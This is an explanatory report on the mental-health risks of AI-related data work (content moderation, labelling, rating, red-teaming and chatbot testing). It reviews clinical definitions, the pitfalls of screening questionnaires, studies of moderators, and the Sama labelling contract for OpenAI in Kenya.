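# Psychological risks at work for people who moderate, rate, red-team and test AI models

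## The jobs, and how psychological harm is measured

AI models depend on a large amount of paid human work. People tag the text and images a model learns from, write answers for it to imitate, score its answers, and attack it to find its faults. Others review what users post on online platforms, and their decisions help train automatic filters. Most of these workers sit at an ordinary computer, often at home, and much of the work is merely tedious.

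Some of this work can cause psychological harm. Workers may be exposed to violent or sexual material. Red-teamers may have to think and write like abusers to find a model's faults. Someone who talks to a chatbot all day may grow attached to it or become unsure what it is. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Researchers have used clinical questionnaires and diagnostic interviews to study content moderators, but the evidence on red-teamers comes mostly from small interview studies, and the evidence on attachment and confusion among workers comes mainly from testimony.

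### Five jobs

Content moderators review material posted by users and decide whether it breaks a platform's rules. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopaedia of the European Union's workplace-safety agency, a user, a site administrator or an outside company flags a post, and a moderator keeps it or removes it, often within seconds and sometimes thousands of times a day. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors, who averaged 33 hours a week and spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Nineteen moderators in the Seattle area averaged 38 hours a week and spent nearly five hours a day on such material.

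Moderation mainly serves the platform, but filters can also learn from each decision. AI systems now make more than 90% of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. OSHwiki nevertheless describes the human workforce as large and still growing, because users are posting more and regulatory demands are increasing.

Data labellers sort or tag text, images, audio or video so that a model can learn from it. They work early in a model's development, and again whenever developers need new examples. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Darius Osborne, a labeller at Meta, describes checking AI-generated videos for blur, surreal errors and inappropriate content. Bisma Farooq, who worked for the data company Invisible Technologies, anonymised images, identified whether text was in Urdu or English, and flagged incorrect language.

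Raters start later, once a model can produce fluent text. They score or compare its answers, and much of their work is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In outline, people first write prompts and ideal answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

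*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, describes in detail the work of a woman using the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, she and several hundred other people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took hours. Developers pay people to write these criteria because a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so people in those professions have to write down what good work looks like. On her second project, Katya judged real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

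Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can fix the fault, usually before release. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) defines the work as simulating bad actors or probing a system for weaknesses. A red-teamer may invent the attacks or send the model a prepared list of prompts, and then reads and judges the responses. Unlike a moderator, a red-teamer who invents attacks writes disturbing material as well as reading it. The nine red-teamers in the paper's survey reported a median of 15 hours of exposure a week, while most respondents overall reported 30 to 40.

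Chatbot testers hold long conversations with a model to judge its manner, persona or safety. This is the least documented of the five jobs. Khaleda Khan did fairly similar work during her six months at xAI, which she described to the Reuters Institute as "being an editor of a robot". She helped train the company's chatbot, Grok, to speak and understand Hindi and Urdu, picked out unnatural phrasing and problems of tone, and traced how the model had arrived at false statements about politics and crime. Raters also do much of this work.

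Workers commonly do more than one of these jobs. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 67 content workers, 20 did both moderation and labelling, and four did both plus red-teaming. A finding about "moderators" may therefore describe people who spent part of the week on other work.

### Who employs them

Laboratories and platforms employ some of these workers directly, but many more work for contractor firms (outsourcing companies or online labour platforms that supply workers to technology companies). The chain of companies can be so long that a worker never learns which one the work is for. Katya's managers, for example, referred only to "the client".

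Of the 166 moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, 19% said they worked for a major technology company and 29% for a vendor, while 52% chose neither description. In Seattle, 42% were direct employees. The typical moderator probably has less job security than those figures suggest, because the researchers found many participants through contractors affiliated with large technology companies. OSHwiki describes most content reviewers as precarious platform workers whom websites rarely employ directly.

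A better-paid group has emerged alongside this workforce. Developers now recruit lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers to train and evaluate their models, through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. Rates reach $150 an hour or more, Tara Milutis reports in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor has found part-time contract work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for tens of thousands of these professionals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that annualised revenue from AI training at Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

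Nobody has a reliable count of the whole workforce. Labour surveys have no occupational code for content reviewers, and neither the EU's statistical office nor the International Labour Organization publishes a figure. According to OSHwiki, case studies and press investigations put the number of moderators at individual large platforms between several thousand and the low tens of thousands. Figures for the professional tier come mainly from the companies themselves. According to an excerpt on the blog beSpacific, Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. Scale AI's figure is best treated as advertising, since it does not show how many of those people are working at any one time.

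### What the clinical terms mean

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The exposure can be direct, but it can also be repeated or extreme contact with the details of such events, as when police officers repeatedly handle reports of child abuse. The manual excludes this indirect kind of exposure if it comes through electronic media, television, films or pictures, "unless this exposure is work related" (reprinted in *Highlights of Changes from DSM-IV to DSM-5*). Watching beheading videos can therefore count as indirect exposure for a moderator who does it for a living, but not for someone who does it outside work. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the current edition keeps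 this exception.

A PTSD diagnosis also requires at least one form of intrusion (unwanted memories, nightmares, flashbacks), at least one form of avoidance, two or more changes for the worse in mood or belief, and two or more signs of constant alertness, such as poor sleep or being easily startled. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause real distress or impairment.

The entry condition fits a moderator who sees footage of real events, but it fits a red-teamer less well if a model generated the abuse on the screen, because the manual's wording is *actual* or threatened harm. A clinician might therefore be unsure whether the diagnosis applies to such a red-teamer, even one with every symptom on the list.

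Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms in someone who saw or heard about harm done to others. It is not a separate DSM diagnosis, but a severe case may also qualify as PTSD. Burnout can affect raters who have never seen a violent image. The World Health Organization describes it as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with exhaustion, growing distance from or cynicism about the job, and a sense of getting little done. It classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

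Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. The *Glossary of Terms* from CIPSRT, a Canadian source on public-safety work, also lists betrayal as a possible cause. The idea came from work with soldiers, some of whom suffered badly from guilt but did not have the fear that is central to PTSD. The term could apply to a red-teamer who has spent the day writing racist prompts, or a moderator who sees a child in danger and can only remove the content.

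Moral injury is also the hardest of these terms to measure. Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, calls the science immature and criticises both its definitions and its measures. Moral injury is not a mental disorder in the DSM, though in September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association added "moral" problems to the manual's category of religious or spiritual problems that may deserve clinical attention, according to a Harvard group that worked on the change. A worker who reports moral injury in an interview is therefore describing an experience rather than a test result.

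### How to read the studies

Most of the numbers in this field come from questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, and researchers usually treat a total of 10 or more out of 27 as a sign of probable depression. The PDS-5 measures symptoms of PTSD, with a cut-off of 27.5 for probable PTSD. The CORE-10 has ten questions on general distress, so a high score doesn't indicate a particular disorder.

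A questionnaire score above a clinical cut-off gives a *probable diagnosis*, because a questionnaire cannot tell depression from an illness or another condition with similar symptoms. A trained interviewer has to ask what explains the answers before a disorder can be established. Gauthier and colleagues used both questionnaires and interviews with their 19 Seattle moderators and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technology support workers.

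| | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Above the PDS-5 cut-off for PTSD | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD at interview | 5% | 0% |
| Above the PHQ-9 cut-off for depression | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder at interview | 16% | 0% |

Five of the moderators were probable cases of PTSD, but the interviewers found PTSD in only one. Eight moderators scored above the cut-off for depression, and the interviewers found a current mood disorder in three, though that category is wider than major depression.

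Simple arithmetic accounts for a good part of such gaps. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite pooled research in which the PHQ-9, at a cut-off of 10, catches 85% of people with major depression (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of people without it (its specificity). The share of people who score above the cut-off is then

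(0.85 × true rate) + (0.15 × (1 − true rate)).

In the 100 studies pooled for *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, 10% of participants had major depression. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 workers would have it. The questionnaire would correctly flag 85 of them, but it would also flag 15% of the 900 workers without it, which is 135 people. In all, 220 workers would score above the cut-off, and most of them would not have major depression. Reporting all 220 as depressed would give a rate of 22%, more than double the true rate.

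The error shrinks as the disorder becomes more common. If 40% of the workers had depression, 43% would score above the cut-off. This is a reason not to dismiss the high rates among moderators too quickly. With the textbook accuracy, the 42% in Seattle would imply a true rate of about 39%, far above the 16% the interviewers found. But the textbook accuracy may not hold for these workers. In the comparison group, eight of 26 people scored above the cut-off and none had a current mood disorder, which is a false-alarm rate of 31%, not 15%. At that rate, the moderators' 42% would imply a true rate of about 21%, much closer to what the interviewers found. This is only a rough check with so few people, and Köse and colleagues warn that standard accuracy figures may not carry over from one population to another.

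The figure was 42% among moderators and 31% in the comparison group, people with similar pay and hours who did not expect to see distressing content, so moderating alone may not explain the 42%. On the questionnaires, the two groups did not differ reliably in depression or PTSD. The interviews did find differences, but the sizes of those differences are uncertain. The finding that moderators were eight times as likely to have a mood disorder rests on three moderators and no one in the comparison group. The large difference in PTSD severity is partly a result of the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and only one person in the comparison group had one. The comparison group also included customer-service staff, whose work has its own strains, and 38% of the group reported hazardous drinking, compared with 11% of moderators.

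The choice of denominator can also mislead. In the international sample, 43 moderators passed the PTSD cut-off, which is 26% of all 166 moderators or 48% of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma. Both percentages appear in the same paper.

A single survey also cannot show whether the exposure or the symptoms came first. If moderators who see more violence report more symptoms (a dose–response relationship), the violence may be the cause, but people who already feel low may also remember more of it. A follow-up helps somewhat. When Gauthier and colleagues returned after three months, the interviewers still found more PTSD symptoms among the moderators but no longer found a difference in depression. But the researchers had not tested anyone before the job began, so they could not rule out that the moderators already differed. They also recruited only people still in work, so the sample left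 out anyone who had quit because of the harm, which may make the job look safer than it is.

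## How reviewing disturbing material harms content moderators

Some moderators have panic attacks, nightmares and unwanted mental images long after a shift ends, even though watching footage of an assault puts them in no physical danger and only a small minority of people who encounter traumatic events of any kind develop PTSD. Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how watching such footage could cause these symptoms, but it comes mostly from research on other groups, and researchers have tested only parts of it on moderators.

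### From the screen to lasting symptoms

People can learn fear by watching others, which Gauthier and colleagues call social fear learning. For example, someone who sees a serious crash on television may start to avoid the junction where it happened, even though they were never hurt there. This learning involves the amygdala, a part of the brain that also matters when people learn fear first-hand. It is normally useful because it keeps people away from dangers they have only seen. It leads to lasting illness less often than a direct threat does, but moderators see more disturbing material than almost anyone else.

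*A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) extends an established theory of PTSD, by the psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark, to moderators, police analysts and others who work with records of other people's trauma. In this model, the effects of viewing such material depend largely on how the brain stores the memory. People ordinarily remember an event as part of their life story, as something that happened at a certain time and is over. They can't place a stranger's assault in that story, because they were never there. If the memory is also full of sights and sounds, a slight resemblance can bring it back. For example, an analyst who has studied an assault in a nightclub may have a flashback on a night out. Woodhams and Duran therefore expect video with sound to be riskier than pictures or audio alone.

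Analysts also come to see many ordinary situations as dangerous, because they learn of attacks in homes, schools, parks and taxis, by strangers and by relatives. One group of digital forensics analysts, who classify images of child abuse, told researchers that "there is nowhere that is actually completely safe". The threat feels current and widespread to them, although each attack is over and happened to someone else.

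Some of the ways people try to protect themselves from this feeling keep it going. Someone who avoids nightclubs doesn't learn that most evenings in one pass safely. Repeatedly going over why an attack happened can strengthen the belief that the world is dangerous. Constant alertness makes it harder to read and trust other people, so the worker gets less comfort from them. Poor sleep makes emotions harder to control. If the intrusive memories, avoidance, bleak beliefs and alertness last and disrupt the person's life, they can amount to PTSD. Depression can develop in much the same way, because habitually thinking negatively about oneself, the world and the future raises the risk of both conditions.

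The theory is less settled on how a worker should look at the material. Ehlers and Clark's model implies that thinking carefully about a case is protective, because it gives the memory a context. Other research suggests the opposite, because more context means more cues that can bring the memory back. It is also unclear whether pushing a memory away makes it return more often or helps a person forget it. These questions matter in practice because moderators have to pay enough attention to the material to make a decision, but Woodhams and Duran don't resolve them.

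*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old patient in Barcelona with no psychiatric history. She had worked as a moderator for five years and had viewed material showing sexual assaults and child sexual abuse. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She distrusted her surroundings, feared intensely for her son's safety and avoided being around him. Her symptoms interfered with her ability to work. Psychological treatment and the antidepressant sertraline helped only partly, and most of her symptoms remained.

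The best reason to think that the work caused her illness is that her fears matched what she saw. One case cannot show how common such an illness is, because a clinic sees only the people who become ill. But other moderators have had similar symptoms. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, interviewed 11 moderators who saw child sexual abuse material at work. Some had intrusive thoughts when near children or during sex, and some avoided children, according to a summary by Gonzalez and Matias (2024) in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*.

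### How many moderators have symptoms

The most detailed figures come from the two samples that Gauthier and colleagues studied. Microsoft funded the work but had no role in the design or analysis. The researchers recruited the 166 international moderators through contractors, targeting workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Their average age was 28, and almost four in five earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. About two-thirds reviewed child abuse material, and a similar share reviewed terrorist content.

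In this group, 26% passed the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% passed the one for probable depression. Physical complaints were even more common, with 69% scoring in the moderate range or above on a questionnaire about headaches, stomach trouble and similar symptoms. Eighteen per cent reported hazardous drinking. The moderators recalled an average of 13 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks. The group's average scores for PTSD and depression were below the clinical cut-offs, so the high rates reflect problems in a large minority of moderators, not across the whole workforce.

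The researchers compared these rates with worldwide estimates of at most 8.4% for PTSD and 10.4% for depression over a year. This exaggerates the gap because it compares questionnaire scores with estimates of actual disorder.

The Seattle sample allows a fairer comparison because it included interviews and a comparison group. Its 19 moderators had rates similar to the international ones on the questionnaires. In the interviews, they had more severe PTSD symptoms than the 26 comparison workers, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.50. The gap between the two averages was therefore one and a half times the typical spread of scores within a group, which is very large for psychology. The gap in raw points was modest, however, with the moderators averaging 5.6 out of 80 and the comparison group 0.04. The effect size is so large mainly because symptoms were rated only in people with a qualifying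 trauma, so almost everyone in the comparison group scored zero.

The risk ratio of 8.22 for a current mood disorder is even more fragile, because it compares three cases among moderators with none in the comparison group. A finite ratio cannot be calculated from zero cases in the comparison group, but replacing the zero with half a case gives about 8.2. A single real case in that group would have cut the ratio to about 4. If the three cases had fallen at random among the 45 participants, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation. The groups did not differ in current major depression, and after three months they no longer differed in mood disorders of any kind.

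Eleven of the 19 moderators had previously had major depression, compared with seven of the 26 other workers. Moderating may have caused some of those episodes, but people with a history of depression may also be more likely to take the job or stay in it. Seventeen of the moderators and 13 of the other workers initially scored in the moderate range or above for physical symptoms, but that difference was no longer reliable at the follow-up.

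A sample of 19 moderators is too small to estimate how common PTSD is in the occupation. One case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%.

Larger surveys by Ruth Spence's group at Middlesex University used the CORE-10, the questionnaire on general distress. In the first, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, 213 moderators began an anonymous online questionnaire and 188 completed the CORE-10. Just over half (53.0%) scored above the threshold separating clinical from non-clinical groups, 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression, and 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Later papers have mixed up these figures. Gonzalez and Matias, for example, report that over half scored 13 or more.

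The researchers had shared that first survey through professional networks and social media, so they could not tell who had ignored it. Moderators in distress may have been more likely to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, addressed this problem by surveying one international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. The rates were lower than in the first survey: 34% scored 13 or more, and 24% were in the moderate-to-severe range. Self-selection may have inflated the earlier figures, but the company's work may also have been milder, since only half of its moderators saw distressing material weekly or more often. Even so, the moderators' average score of 10.7 was more than double the 4.7 that an earlier study had found in the general population.

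The job does not make everyone feel worse. Of the 160 moderators, 89 had moved from customer support at the same company, and half of these said their wellbeing had improved.

### What goes with worse symptoms

Gauthier and colleagues also used regression to look for features of the work and the person that were associated with more severe symptoms. Regression estimates how strongly each factor is associated with symptoms while holding certain other factors constant. In the table, a coefficient of 0.50 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on a factor tended to be half a standard deviation higher on symptoms. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would rarely produce.

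| Factor | PTSD, international | Depression, international | PTSD, Seattle | Depression, Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative automatic thoughts | 0.67* | 0.74* | 0.39* | 0.72* |
| Current life stress | 0.27* | 0.46* | 0.37 | 0.55* |
| Avoidant coping | 0.31* | 0.30* | 0.15 | 0.34* |
| Distress from the worst intrusive memory | 0.49* | 0.36* | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Better workplace culture | −0.06 | −0.16* | −0.11 | −0.32* |
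| Hours a day on distressing content | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Negative thoughts had the strongest link with symptoms, and the number of hours had one of the weakest. Avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking to cope, was also linked to more symptoms. Among the international moderators, those who told fewer people about the job also had more symptoms. The researchers conclude that a company's working conditions and how a person responds matter as well as exposure.

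Some of the results fit the theory of how watching disturbing material leads to illness. The distress caused by a person's worst intrusive memory mattered more than the number of such memories. In Seattle, the moderators and the comparison group began with similar numbers of intrusive memories of work, but the moderators found theirs more upsetting. Three months later the moderators also had more of them, about 11 in two weeks compared with about four. The evidence for other parts of the theory was weaker. People who tended to think in vivid mental images had more PTSD symptoms in the international sample but not in Seattle. Empathy, which in theory makes other people's suffering more frightening to watch, had no clear link with PTSD in either sample.

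The questionnaire on negative thoughts partly measures the illness, which makes the stronger link between negative thoughts and illness less impressive. It asks how often people think, for example, that they are failures or have a bleak future. Feeling like a failure is also a symptom of depression, and negative beliefs are a symptom of PTSD. A depressed person will score high on both this questionnaire and the one for depression, whatever the cause. The number of hours at a screen doesn't overlap with the symptoms in this way.

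The follow-up does not remove this problem. In Seattle, negative thoughts at the start predicted PTSD symptoms (0.64) and depression (0.68) three months later, and avoidant coping also predicted both. But these models did not control for initial symptoms. Someone who was depressed at the first interview was likely to have bleak thoughts then and to be depressed three months later, even if the thoughts had no effect of their own. The findings on workplace culture have a similar weakness, because a depressed worker may judge an employer more harshly. None of the workplace factors predicted symptoms at three months.

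Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who tackled problems directly had less distress and secondary trauma, and those who avoided problems had more. The paper is inconsistent about emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from others, linking it to lower distress in one passage and higher distress in others. Because the moderators were surveyed only once, the study can't show whether avoidance causes distress or results from it.

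### Whether more exposure does more harm

Spence's group reports a dose–response relationship between exposure and symptoms, but Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure. The disagreement matters because limiting exposure, an obvious way to protect moderators, would achieve little if the amount of exposure did not affect symptoms.

Spence and DeMarco compared people by how often they saw content that distressed them, adjusting for sex, age, location and time in the job. On a 40-point distress scale, the 29% who saw it every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often or never. On a secondary trauma scale from 17 to 85, they scored 8.7 and 8.9 points higher, respectively.

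In these figures, distress appears to jump with daily exposure rather than rise steadily as exposure becomes more frequent. Moderators who saw distressing content every week or month had almost the same distress levels as those who rarely or never saw it. Even among those who saw it daily, about a third (16 of 46) had healthy or low distress scores, compared with about two-thirds of everyone else.

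Daily exposure was not associated with lower wellbeing, and the group had found the same in its first survey. Spence and DeMarco suggest that their wellbeing scale is too general to detect strain from a particular job. People with more distress did report lower wellbeing, so exposure may have an indirect effect, through distress, that was too weak for a survey of this size to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues' results on hours of exposure differ from Spence's partly because the samples differed. Everyone in Gauthier's international group had to spend at least six hours a week on moderation, and most spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content. The group included few people who almost never saw anything upsetting, as some moderators in Spence's surveys did. If the main difference is between occasional and daily exposure, comparing two hours a day with four could easily miss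 it.

This explanation works less well for Seattle, where the researchers analysed moderators and comparison workers together, so hours of exposure ranged from almost none to a large part of the day. But the sample was too small to give a precise estimate. The best estimate was that each extra hour a day was associated with 0.3 more points on the depression questionnaire, or about 1.5 points for a typical moderator, but the true total could plausibly be zero or more than four points. In the table, the coefficient for hours and depression in Seattle (0.17) is about as large as the one for workplace culture in the international group (0.16). Only the second is marked as statistically significant, mostly because the international sample was much bigger.

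The surveys also define exposure differently. Gauthier and colleagues asked how many hours people spent sorting potentially distressing content. Spence and DeMarco measured how often moderators saw content that they themselves found distressing. People who are already anxious will probably find more of it distressing, so this result may overstate the effect of the material. The group's first survey reduced this risk by asking about things that "the average person might find upsetting", and it still found more distress among people exposed daily than among those exposed less than monthly. None of these measures records how extreme the material was, whether it had sound, or how much a person had seen over their career.

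The estimated link between exposure and distress also depends on what else the model includes. In that first survey, moderators exposed daily scored 3.4 points higher on distress than those exposed less than once a month. The researchers then added three questions to the model: whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The gap shrank to 1.1 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Exposure had added about three percentage points to the share of variation in distress that the model explained, while the three questions about working conditions added 23.

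The researchers read this as a sign that good colleagues and feedback protect moderators from the content. That may be true, but their analysis doesn't test it. They would have had to show that distress rises less with exposure among people who have support than among people who lack it. The same results would appear if the moderators with the most exposure also happened to have the worst working conditions. They could also appear if the exposure itself made people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks, in which case controlling for those things would hide part of the harm. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty switching off from work may be a symptom of distress rather than a cause.

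The international analysis by Gauthier and colleagues has the same problem. It estimated the effect of hours while holding constant the number of intrusive memories and the distress they caused. According to the theory, exposure does harm mainly through these memories. The analysis therefore tested only whether extra hours do harm beyond the memories they produce, which is a much narrower question than whether extra hours are harmful.

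Studies of the general public suggest that how much disturbing material people see can matter when the amount varies widely between them. *It matters what you see* describes a survey of 4,675 Americans after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, in which people who took in more hours of coverage a day during the following week had more symptoms of acute stress. Six or more hours a day predicted stress more strongly than having been at the scene. *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* reports a similar pattern after the attacks of 7 October 2023 in Israel, where each further step on a scale of exposure to gory videos was associated with 26% higher odds of PTSD. But these people chose what to watch, and frightened people may have watched more. They were also following attacks on their own country, whereas moderators mostly see strangers.

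In Spence's first survey, people who had worked longer as moderators did not have more symptoms, perhaps because they had grown used to the material or because those who suffered most had left. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, a large outsourcing company that also employs the researchers. Over roughly the first year of the job, the moderators' scores for secondary traumatic stress hardly changed, while burnout rose slightly and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

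That is some evidence against steady deterioration, but the moderators were a selected group, because the company screens applicants for psychological traits. All the participants also had access to its resilience training, and the study had no comparison group without it. By the last survey, only 131 of the 311 remained in the data. Judging from the published averages, the 180 who were missing had scored nearly two points higher for secondary traumatic stress at the middle survey than those who stayed. The gap is small, and some of the 180 had joined too late to reach the final survey, but it is in the direction one would expect if struggling moderators were more likely to leave.

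The findings conflict less than they appear to. Moderators who see distressing material every day probably do worse than those who see it occasionally, and working conditions probably matter too. Nobody has shown how much harm an extra hour does, or whether the work is safe below a certain number of hours.

### What researchers cannot yet measure

Part of the uncertainty comes from the questionnaires. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies to find measures validated in similar occupations. They identified 12 that might suit people who review content, but found that most would need changes first.

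Psychologists designed many of these scales for therapists, nurses and social workers, who meet the people they help. Moderators have no clients, usually cannot help anyone directly and never learn what happened next, so some of the questions do not fit their work. The questionnaire in the TaskUs study comes from research on helping professions and includes a question about whether people have felt on edge because of their "helping". Moderators who do not think of themselves as helpers might answer no even if the videos have left them on edge, so a stable score on this scale is weaker evidence of stable health than it seems.

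Some scales are also unsuitable for testing whether more exposure does more harm. Four of the eight items on the Vicarious Trauma Scale, which was first tested on lawyers, concern the nature of the work, including whether it involves distressing material, so people with more exposure will score higher almost automatically. Spence's group instead wrote its own 17-item scale of secondary trauma. Answers to its items correlate well with one another, but that alone does not show that people with high scores need treatment.

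These scales have also been tested in few languages. Much of the world's moderation takes place in India, the Philippines, Kenya and other countries where few researchers have tested them. Gonzalez and Matias found validation studies of the main scale for secondary traumatic stress in only three languages and five countries. For a longer scale of beliefs about safety and trust, they found studies only in English. They considered only papers published in English, so they may have missed some work. The surveys of moderators are also biased towards English speakers. Gauthier and colleagues admitted only English speakers, and everyone in Spence and DeMarco's sample could read and speak English, so the figures hardly cover moderators who work entirely in Hindi, Swahili or Tagalog.

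Gonzalez and Matias therefore warn against using these scores to compare countries or contractors. If moderators in Manila score higher for burnout than moderators in Bogotá, the reason may be their working conditions, how people in each place talk about exhaustion, or the translation. They think companies should try to reduce the harm without waiting for better scales. They recommend that researchers work with clinicians who can combine questionnaires with diagnosis, as Gauthier and colleagues did in Seattle. In the most useful next study, researchers would do this with a much larger group, interview people before their first day of moderating, and keep following those who quit.

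## What raters and data labellers are exposed to

Raters and data labellers sometimes handle the same subjects as content moderators, including murder, suicide and child abuse. But they often read about these things instead of watching them, may come across them in the middle of harmless work, and usually have to study each item more closely. Nobody knows whether these differences make the work safer or more dangerous than moderation. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews, leaked documents and company statements, and there is hardly any clinical research.

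### How the work differs from moderation

Raters usually spend longer on each item than moderators, who often decide within seconds, because a rater has to understand an exchange well enough to judge it. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes how hundreds of contractors do this for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user wanted, and rates and critiques several of ChatGPT's answers. If the conversation is about a rape, the contractor has to think about the rape while reading, summarising, rating and critiquing.

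In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) argue that labelling hate speech is harder on people than moderating it, because labellers must look at each item carefully enough to choose among several labels. That is plausible, but research on PTSD has not settled whether close attention to disturbing material is harmful or protective.

Text may be less harmful than video. Woodhams and Duran's theory links flashbacks to memories full of sights and sounds, and a written description contains neither. But readers can still picture what they read. One Kenyan labeller had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child.

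Raters may also have less warning. Gauthier and colleagues counted people as moderators only if they expected some of the content to be distressing, and a rater on a general project may not expect that. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* describes tasks at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, that ranged from photos of dog faeces to questions about prisoners who refuse orders. Scale AI says it always warns workers about sensitive topics, but a company can warn people about a real user's conversation only if a person or program has already checked it. A shock in the middle of dull work could be worse than one a person has prepared for, though a day with one disturbing item is probably easier than a day full of them. No study of raters has compared occasional, unexpected exposure with frequent, expected exposure.

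### Material collected to train filters

A safety filter is a program that detects harmful text or images. To build one, developers collect many examples and pay people to look at each one and label it with a category such as violence or hate speech. They then train the program to predict the labels. The filter can block a chatbot's harmful answers or remove similar material from the data used to train later models.

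The best-documented case is from 2021 and 2022. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes it, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco company that employed labellers in Kenya. About three dozen workers were in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. From November 2021, OpenAI sent them tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

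Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. That leaves two to four minutes per passage by the workers' count and nearly eight by Sama's. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeller with 250 passages of 1,000 words each would have had to read more than 460 words a minute without a break, so if anyone met the highest quota, most of their passages must have been much shorter.

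Labelling could also require fine judgements. One worker had to classify an erotic story that began with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, but the document Perrigo saw contained no reply. Reading fiction would probably not count as exposure to a traumatic event in a PTSD diagnosis, however much it upset her.

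All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. They also said counselling sessions were unhelpful, and were rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

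Most of the labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, including a bonus of about $70 a month for the explicit material. Senior staff could earn up to $2. Sama said the range was $1.46 to $3.74 and that the $12.50 an hour it charged OpenAI also covered its other costs.

The arrangement ended after a separate pilot project in February 2022, in which Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. But its employees said managers had told them the reason was a TIME investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

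The cancellation ended the workers' exposure, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the staff replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

Perrigo had four accounts and no clinical measurements, which is too little to tell how common such distress was among three dozen people. However, the documents show unusually clearly what the Kenyan workers were exposed to, and OpenAI confirmed that they had contributed to its filter.

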